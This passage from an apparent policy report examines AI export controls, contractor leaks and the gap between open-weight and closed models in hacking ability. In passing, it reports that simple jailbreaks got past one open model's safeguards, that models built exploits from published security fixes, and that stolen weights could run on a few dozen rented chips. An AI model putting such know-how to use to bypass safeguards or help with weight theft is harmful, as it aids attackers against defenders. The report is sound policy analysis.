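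Congress could settle part of the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). BIS could use the new power only if use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

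Supporters such as FDD Action, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), say the bill closes the chip-rental loophole. Mayer Brown sees Congress's consideration of the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims. In August the bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it by then. Even if the bill passed, the government would still have to show that a model such as Fable 5 is a controlled item.

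### What the order meant for contractors with foreign staff

The order's terms would have been hardest on firms that work for customers in several countries. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian system integrator, has agreed with Anthropic to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and governments. Under the June terms, such a company would have needed a licence to use Fable 5 at all, because it is not incorporated in the United States. An American integrator could have kept access for its American staff but would have needed a licence for an engineer in Warsaw, or for one in Texas on a work visa.

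Its customers would have had the same problem. An American hospital that lets an outside firm run its software would need to know the nationality of that firm's staff and any subcontractors' staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider internal controls that check AI users' nationality. Defence contractors already do this for controlled designs, but a company that sells AI subscriptions to the public usually has little more than a customer's email address and payment details.

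The 26 June exemption covered only the chosen partners and their foreign employees. Mayer Brown describes the letter as covering employees, so it may exclude outsourced staff who work in a partner's offices but are on another firm's payroll.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The contractor's employee who helped an online group reach Mythos Preview in April had valid credentials, and if that person was American, a rule like the June order would have made no difference. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold exploits to a Russian broker, was a citizen of a close ally and had trusted access. A nationality rule would also have delayed thousands of harmless engineers.

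### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had tried before to control something that people could send over a wire. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a munition. Companies could generally export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French student found one in eight days with borrowed machines. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key is 2^88 times harder to guess than a 40-bit one.

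Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the encryption controls failed because researchers published the methods, programmers shared free software that used them, and American companies complained of losing business. Foreigners did not need American products, since a competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published description. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

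Open-weight models pose the same problem, because anyone can copy their weights. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a Moonshot model whose weights were about to become public. It broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in six or seven. Export controls on American models cannot stop people from getting that ability through Kimi K3.

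A closed model on its maker's servers is much harder to copy than encryption software, so satellite navigation is a better comparison. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the power to deny the signal in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Control over a service can therefore work technically for a long time and still push other countries to build replacements. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same of AI, but doubt that more than a handful of states can afford to train frontier models.

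### The control on model weights that BIS never enforced

BIS wrote a control on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 to the list of dual-use items. Exporters use an item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) to determine which rules apply to it.

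The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. At full speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 989 trillion operations per second, would need about 117 days to reach that total. Training would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. According to the law firm King & Spalding, open-weight models were outside the control. The entry also covered weights that a developer produced abroad on chips made with American technology, so moving a training run to another country would not have avoided the control.

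The rule also sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes faced near-total restrictions, and everyone else faced caps on imported computing power. A further provision, included in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, warned cloud companies to be suspicious when a foreign-owned customer wanted help training a model above the threshold. The drafters thus saw that a contractor might help create controlled weights without carrying them anywhere.

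Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The announcement did not amend the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies were left to weigh the risk for themselves. ECCN 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but the department did not use it. The entry would have been of limited help anyway, because it covered transfers of weights and Commerce wanted to stop people from using the models.

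BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, in the rule that introduced the new limits on rented computing. The United States had in effect replaced a published threshold, which it never applied, with a letter to one company, and the letter had no published threshold.

### SIPRI on algorithms, data and models

Most countries have neither kind of control, so they have to fit AI into lists written for other goods. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explained in 2026 that an algorithm, a training dataset or a trained model may count as software or as technology under the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. Software is controlled if a list names it, or if it was specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Technology is controlled only if it is required for a controlled item to reach its controlled level of performance.

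These tests don't restrict general-purpose AI, because a basic learning algorithm has many uses and no particular weapon requires it. Training data become easier to classify as people select and label them for a purpose. A million unsorted photographs are probably free to export, but they may need a licence once someone has marked every tank in them for a missile's guidance system. SIPRI notes that many arms producers commission their own datasets, which makes the intended use easier to prove. A contractor that trained a targeting model on footage of one government's drone strikes could therefore need a licence to sell the model to another government, depending on how closely it had fitted the model to a listed weapon.

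Material in the public domain is generally exempt. States can also control unlisted items through "catch-all" rules if the buyer will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military purposes in a country under a UN arms embargo. Kolja Brockmann adds that governments interpret these criteria differently, and that some companies do not realise they are exporters. Officials cannot see a model cross a border, so they depend on audits and digital forensics to find violations.

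SIPRI proposes that governments state which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on how they apply the tests. It also suggests new list entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, and wider military end-use controls for high-risk buyers. These steps would help most with specialised products. The lists would still not cover a general model that a customer puts to military use, so it would be controlled only if the seller knew of the use and a catch-all rule applied.

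### What American rules cover in December 2026

| What a contractor might supply abroad | Current American control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licences for China and certain other countries, and for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Rentals below the threshold |
| Weights of a closed model | End-use rules and individual letters, but no list entry | Ordinary sales in friendly countries |
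| Weights of an open model | None, because they are published | Any user, including a foreign army |
| Hosted access to a model | None in general since Commerce lifted the June order | Foreign subsidiaries, resellers and outsourced staff |
| A model or dataset made for a listed weapon | Licence under the arms or dual-use rules | General models adapted after delivery |
| Skilled help from Americans | Licence for defence services and some chip work | Training general-purpose models |

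Developers set most of the remaining limits on hosted models themselves. Anthropic, for example, bans Chinese-owned customers and stores Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, which lets it look for misuse. The government relies on the voluntary arrangements that followed the June order, but it can still send another "is informed" letter at any time. A developer that receives one has to comply before disputing its legality.

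## What the cases share, where they differ and how large the risk is

American rules now control chips more tightly than models or skilled people. Whether that emphasis is right depends on what contractors have taken abroad and what happened next. The table compares the nine cases. "Unintended users" are people whom neither the maker nor the government that approved the deal meant to have the capability.

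| Case | What travelled | Which state wanted it stopped | Could others copy it freely? | Could the maker cut it off? | Time until unintended users had it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner Group | Fighters, trainers, some heavy weapons | United States, not Russia | No | Russia could stop money and arms | No confirmed case | US sanctions, Russian takeover in 2023 |
| NSO Group | Pegasus and its updates | United States from 2021, not Israel | Hardly | Yes | No known leak, but buyers misused it | Trade blacklist 2021, US court ban 2025, Polish charges 2026 |
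| Intellexa | Predator and its updates | United States from 2023 | Hardly | Apparently | No known leak, but buyers misused it | US sanctions 2024, Greek convictions 2026 |
| Project Raven | Skills of former US intelligence staff | United States | No, but staff could teach | No | At once, with a working iPhone tool within a year | Penalties and job limits 2021 |
| Trenchant | At least eight exploit components | United States and allies | Yes | No | At once for a Russian broker, perhaps two years for criminals | Prison and sanctions 2026 |
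| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted access, perhaps not across a border | None | Only its answers | Yes | Same day | None made public |
| Chinese firms' use of American AI | Models' answers, rented chips | United States | Answers yes, chips no | Accounts yes, saved answers no | Unclear, but chip rental went on for years | Closed accounts, chip-rental rule and Megaspeed listing in 2026 |
| Palantir's Maven abroad | A military system with language models | None | No | Partly, by ending updates | No reported case | None |
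| June 2026 export order | Hosted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | United States | Only their answers | Yes, within hours | No confirmed case | Order lifted after 18 days |

Governments tolerated nearly half of these transfers. Russia paid for Wagner, Israel licensed Pegasus, Greece licensed an export of Predator to Madagascar, and the United States supports the sale of Maven to its allies. Tighter export law in those four countries would have changed little, because the officials applying it favoured the sales. Opposition came from other governments, victims and phone makers such as Apple.

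The United States opposed four of the others, but contractors' staff provably broke its rules in only two of them, Raven and Trenchant. Chinese companies could lawfully rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026, and the June order banned a service that had been legal earlier that day. No government had set any limit on Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had chosen the customers itself. A state may therefore expect private firms to keep a capability at home without having any rule that requires them to.

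Ease of copying matters too. Among the finished tools, only Trenchant's exploits could pass from buyer to buyer without further help from their maker, and these may have ended up with thieves running fake finance websites. Pegasus and Predator need fresh exploits and working servers, so a stolen copy is much less useful.

Punishment came years after the conduct. Raven's managers changed employer in January 2016 and settled with prosecutors in September 2021. Williams confessed more than three years after his first sale to the Russian broker, and the Athens court convicted Intellexa's executives about five years after the attacks on Greek phones. Anthropic, by contrast, took only hours to switch off two models.

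Journalists, researchers or prosecutors exposed some of the nine cases, and the companies and governments involved announced the others. Nobody can therefore use them to estimate how often hidden transfers happen. None involves the weights of a closed frontier model crossing a border. Either that has not happened, or whoever did it has kept quiet, as Williams did.

### The risk for each thing that can travel

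A leak of closed weights would do the most damage, and the physical obstacles to it are small. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them could hold the model, and a few more would provide working memory. The November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre rent up to 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. The sizes of the leading American models are secret, but even a model ten times as large as Kimi K3 would fit on that many chips. Chip controls therefore make it harder to train a frontier model but would hardly hinder someone who only wanted to run a stolen one.

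Finished tools seem to have done the most harm so far. Adverts spread two of them, Coruna and DarkSword, to iPhones in more than 47 countries. AI is also making some of these tools much cheaper. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model worked out how to attack flaws in Firefox by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. If a victim simply loaded a web page, the attacker could read any file on the computer. The method worked on six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

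Williams's first contract was worth about $240,000, and DarkMatter paid more than $1.3 million for its second package of exploits. An unreported flaw can stay useful for years, whereas the Firefox attacks stop working when the next update arrives. Spies who want to break into a particular phone will still pay for unreported flaws, but thieves can make do with the cheaper attacks, so they need corrupt insiders less than they used to.

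Hosted access is the easiest to obtain, and an online forum reached Mythos Preview on its first day. It is also the easiest to end, and once an account closes, the user keeps only the saved answers. While access lasts, the maker's safeguards stay in place. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never got past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic published the study and competes with Z.ai, but the direction of the result is unsurprising, because whoever holds a model's weights can train its refusals away.

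The risk from people who take their skills abroad is the hardest to assess. DarkMatter could not have built Karma in 2016 without the Americans it hired, and later penalties did not undo what their Emirati colleagues had learned. Skills have also spread from war zones, although there is little sign so far that knowledge of AI has. A researcher who moves to a foreign AI laboratory brings judgement about which experiments are worth running, but that judgement is valuable only if the laboratory has the chips and data to run them. This risk builds slowly, and governments have almost no way to reverse it.

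Compute is easier to control than the other transfers because chips are expensive, few companies make them, and a government can refuse a licence before they ship. However, a customer who rents chips keeps the trained model after the rental ends. Distilled answers and hired researchers also do not produce a competitive model without compute. The risk from compute is therefore moderate on its own and large in combination with the other transfers.

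### The case that open-weight models make contractors unimportant

A foreign government has little reason to bribe a contractor's employee if it can download a model nearly as good. This is a serious argument, and how far it holds depends on the gap between open-weight and closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest closed leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

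The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) compares models on an index of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both closed models from April, and 171 for the leading closed models in October. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

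Other measurements differ somewhat. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier in cyber skills and one from six months earlier overall. In that comparison, open models were closer in cyber skills than in general ability, the opposite of the pattern at the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimates of the overall gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to an average of four months in early 2026. The gap has stayed within a range of months, and nothing in these figures suggests it will soon close or widen to years.

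Open models are also cheaper. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt to attack a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the comparable Claude models. A government that only wants a capable general model can use an open one instead of stealing one.

### What the tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 found

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, released on 23 July 2026, is the most detailed public test of an open model's hacking skills. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model is given a flaw and tries to build an attack from it. The benchmark gives credit for each stage, from crashing the browser to running code of the attacker's choosing, which gives the attacker control of the target.

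Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2, at 24 percent. But all of Kimi K3's points came from the earlier stages. It achieved full code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

These comparisons have limits that affect the results in different ways. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less from them than the scores suggest, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise easily detected activity, which made the exercise easier than a real break-in. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating relied on ExploitBench alone.

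In July, then, an open model could not replace a leaked closed one for someone who needed working exploits, but that changed within weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said the model was so good at exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai evaluated the model with vetted security partners and then released the weights. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own.

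The AI researcher Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". His evidence was that a comparable open model had been available for more than a month and little had visibly changed. He revisited the claim a few weeks later in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written in late October after a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October". He largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous about it.

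If Lambert is right, a contractor who leaked Mythos Preview would have done limited harm. But the calm after August is weak evidence of what a leak in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers who obtained the model in April would have faced software that nobody had yet checked with it.

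### How many months a leak is worth

The value of a leak can be put as simple arithmetic. Let G be the number of months between a closed model's release and the first open-weight model that matches it. Let d be the number of months between the closed model's release and the day when a receiver gets a working copy through a contractor. The receiver's advantage over everyone who waits for the free download is

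A = G − d

If the leak happens before release, d is negative and the advantage is longer than the gap. The table uses Raschka's three months for general ability and 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range, for cyber skills, then halves and doubles each figure.

| Gap between closed and open models | Leak on release day | Leak two months after release | Leak two months before release |
|---|---|---|---|
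| General ability, halved: 1.5 months | 1.5 | None | 3.5 |
| General ability, December 2026: 3 months | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| General ability, doubled: 6 months | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Cyber skills, halved: 3.25 months | 3.25 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| Cyber skills, October 2026: 6.5 months | 6.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Cyber skills, doubled: 13 months | 13 | 11 | 15 |

When the leak takes time, the advantage changes by a larger proportion than the gap does. With a delay of two months, halving the cyber gap cuts the advantage by almost three-quarters, from 4.5 months to 1.25, and doubling the gap raises it to 11 months. Changes on this scale are plausible, since the open releases that Raschka lists came out between 64 and 175 days behind.

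Mythos Preview provides a rough check. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and the forum's members gained access the same day, so d was zero. If they had stolen the weights, their advantage would have lasted about 4.7 months, until the weights of GLM-5.3 were due around 28 August. By Epoch AI's index it would have lasted longer, because GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview in mid-October, more than six months after the announcement. The forum had only a login, so its advantage could last only as long as the login worked. The public record covers the first 16 days of access.

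A gap of a few months matters more in hacking than in most fields, because defenders use that time to repair their software. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time for them. A leak on the first day lets an attacker start at the same time as the defenders, who have to find and fix many flaws while the attacker needs only one that still works.

By the same arithmetic, each month that a laboratory holds back its strongest model adds a month to the time a leak of that model would save the recipient. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models. If so, a contractor with access to a laboratory's internal systems could offer a larger lead than the published gap.

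### What a free download leaves out

Downloading the weights gives a user a model but not the skill to build the next one. Knowledge of training methods, failed experiments and which data improves a model stays with the people who did the work, including staff of data suppliers such as Mercor. An open-weight model may make these people more attractive to a foreign employer, because they can build on it instead of starting from nothing.

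Somebody also has to connect the model to tools and data. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that cyber risk comes from the whole system, meaning the model, the software that directs it, its tools and how freely it can act. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that would like to sell such systems, but the Chinese army's contracting supports the point. The army kept hiring private companies to build tools on DeepSeek's models after DeepSeek released the weights for free, so open weights have so far been good for integrators' business.

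People also cannot download a model that nobody has published. For example, Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write exploits before releasing it. The best open-weight model overall may therefore disappoint someone who wants a hacking tool.

The effect on deniability is more mixed. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no records with a provider, whereas hosted access does. But if investigators trace an attack to the state, it has nobody else to blame. Wagner gave Russia someone else to blame for eight years, and a private hacking company could do the same for a state, whichever model the company uses.

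Another problem with treating open models as the reason not to worry about contractors is that the gap may be narrow partly because access through intermediaries has been so easy. If the American accusations are right, several of the Chinese companies behind the best open models improved them with answers from American models, some of them obtained through false accounts. Tighter control of that access could widen the gap and make a leak more valuable.

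On this evidence, the contractor channel is a moderate risk for frontier AI as a whole. It can give a rival general capabilities a few months early, which is rarely decisive. The risk is considerably larger for cyber skills and unreleased models, where the lead is longer and the first months matter most.

### Are mercenaries and spyware a fair comparison?

One could argue that the older cases are a poor guide to AI, and some of the differences are substantial. A government measure against a frontier model can shut down a service that hospitals and banks use, as the June order did, while the same measure would only inconvenience a spyware vendor.

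A copied model would also stay useful longer than a copied exploit. Apple's updates make a copied exploit less effective, but nobody can issue an update that disables a copied model. The model keeps all its abilities, even as better models overtake it and defenders fix the flaws it can find. The ten months Coruna took to go from targeted spying to mass theft are therefore not a forecast for leaked weights, which could also spread faster.

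The concentration of computing power, by contrast, makes frontier AI easier to control than spyware. Spyware vendors can start up with a few skilled people in any country that tolerates them. Frontier models need enormous computing power, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of it. Washington could stop Fable 5 with a single letter because one American company ran it, an option no government ever had with Predator.

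Wagner is the weakest comparison, because Russia could take back most of the group's men. Trenchant is the closest to a theft of model weights, since in both a trusted employee can copy a file that nobody can take back.

The comparison works best for how private firms behave, and the AI cases already confirm it there. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent bought American services through Singapore much as QuaDream sold spyware through Cyprus. Anthropic, like NSO, apparently learned of one misuse from outsiders. Because these similarities do not depend on how dangerous the product is, they are more useful for designing controls than for predicting damage.

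### Which controls have worked

Cutting off access has the best record. Saudi Arabia's Pegasus systems began to fail in 2020 when NSO could no longer maintain them, NSO disconnected ten customers for abuse, and Anthropic shut down two models worldwide in one evening. The method works only if the maker still runs the service or supplies its updates, and if somebody notices the misuse. It becomes less effective as governments demand systems that run on their own machines, as Poland has done with Maven. Developers permanently lose this option when they release open weights, as UK AISI points out, because users can run copies that developers can't see or stop.

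Supplier security comes next. The evidence for it is indirect because prevented thefts leave little trace, but lapses are easier to see. Williams could copy tools without a second person's approval and then oversee the inquiry into their loss, and a contractor's login and details from Mercor's leak were enough to gain access to Mythos Preview. Two-person approval for copying and narrower contractor accounts would have made both breaches harder at little cost. For model weights, supplier security should rank first, because no other control works once the file has been taken.

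Checking who the real customer is works when there are few customers. American officials allowed Mythos 5 back first because they could approve its users by name. Anthropic's report of about 25,000 fraudulent accounts shows how the same check fails when there are many customers. Israel knew exactly which governments had Pegasus, but that knowledge did not determine how those governments would behave. Customer checks are most useful as preparation for cutting off a customer's access.

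Prosecuting individuals has ended or interrupted careers that sanctions on companies did not. Founders can rename a company in days, but that would not spare someone like Williams, who received an 87-month sentence. FinFisher became insolvent after German prosecutors pursued it. However, prosecution reaches only people within a court's power, and it is slow. In the Raven, Trenchant and Intellexa cases, three to six years passed between offence and outcome, while the advantage from a leaked model lasts perhaps three to seven months. A trial therefore comes too late to remove that advantage. Its value lies in deterring other employees, an effect nobody has measured.

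Tracing owners has the weakest record, partly because governments have barely tried it. Intellexa's companies in several countries kept Predator available after American sanctions on its founder. BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries to help trade talks, and Anthropic concedes that its ban on Chinese-owned customers is hard to enforce. The rule on rented chips is the first to require foreign businesses to look for the ultimate parent of a computing customer. The number of existing data centres that apply for licences before the February 2027 deadline will be the first sign of whether operators know who their customers are.
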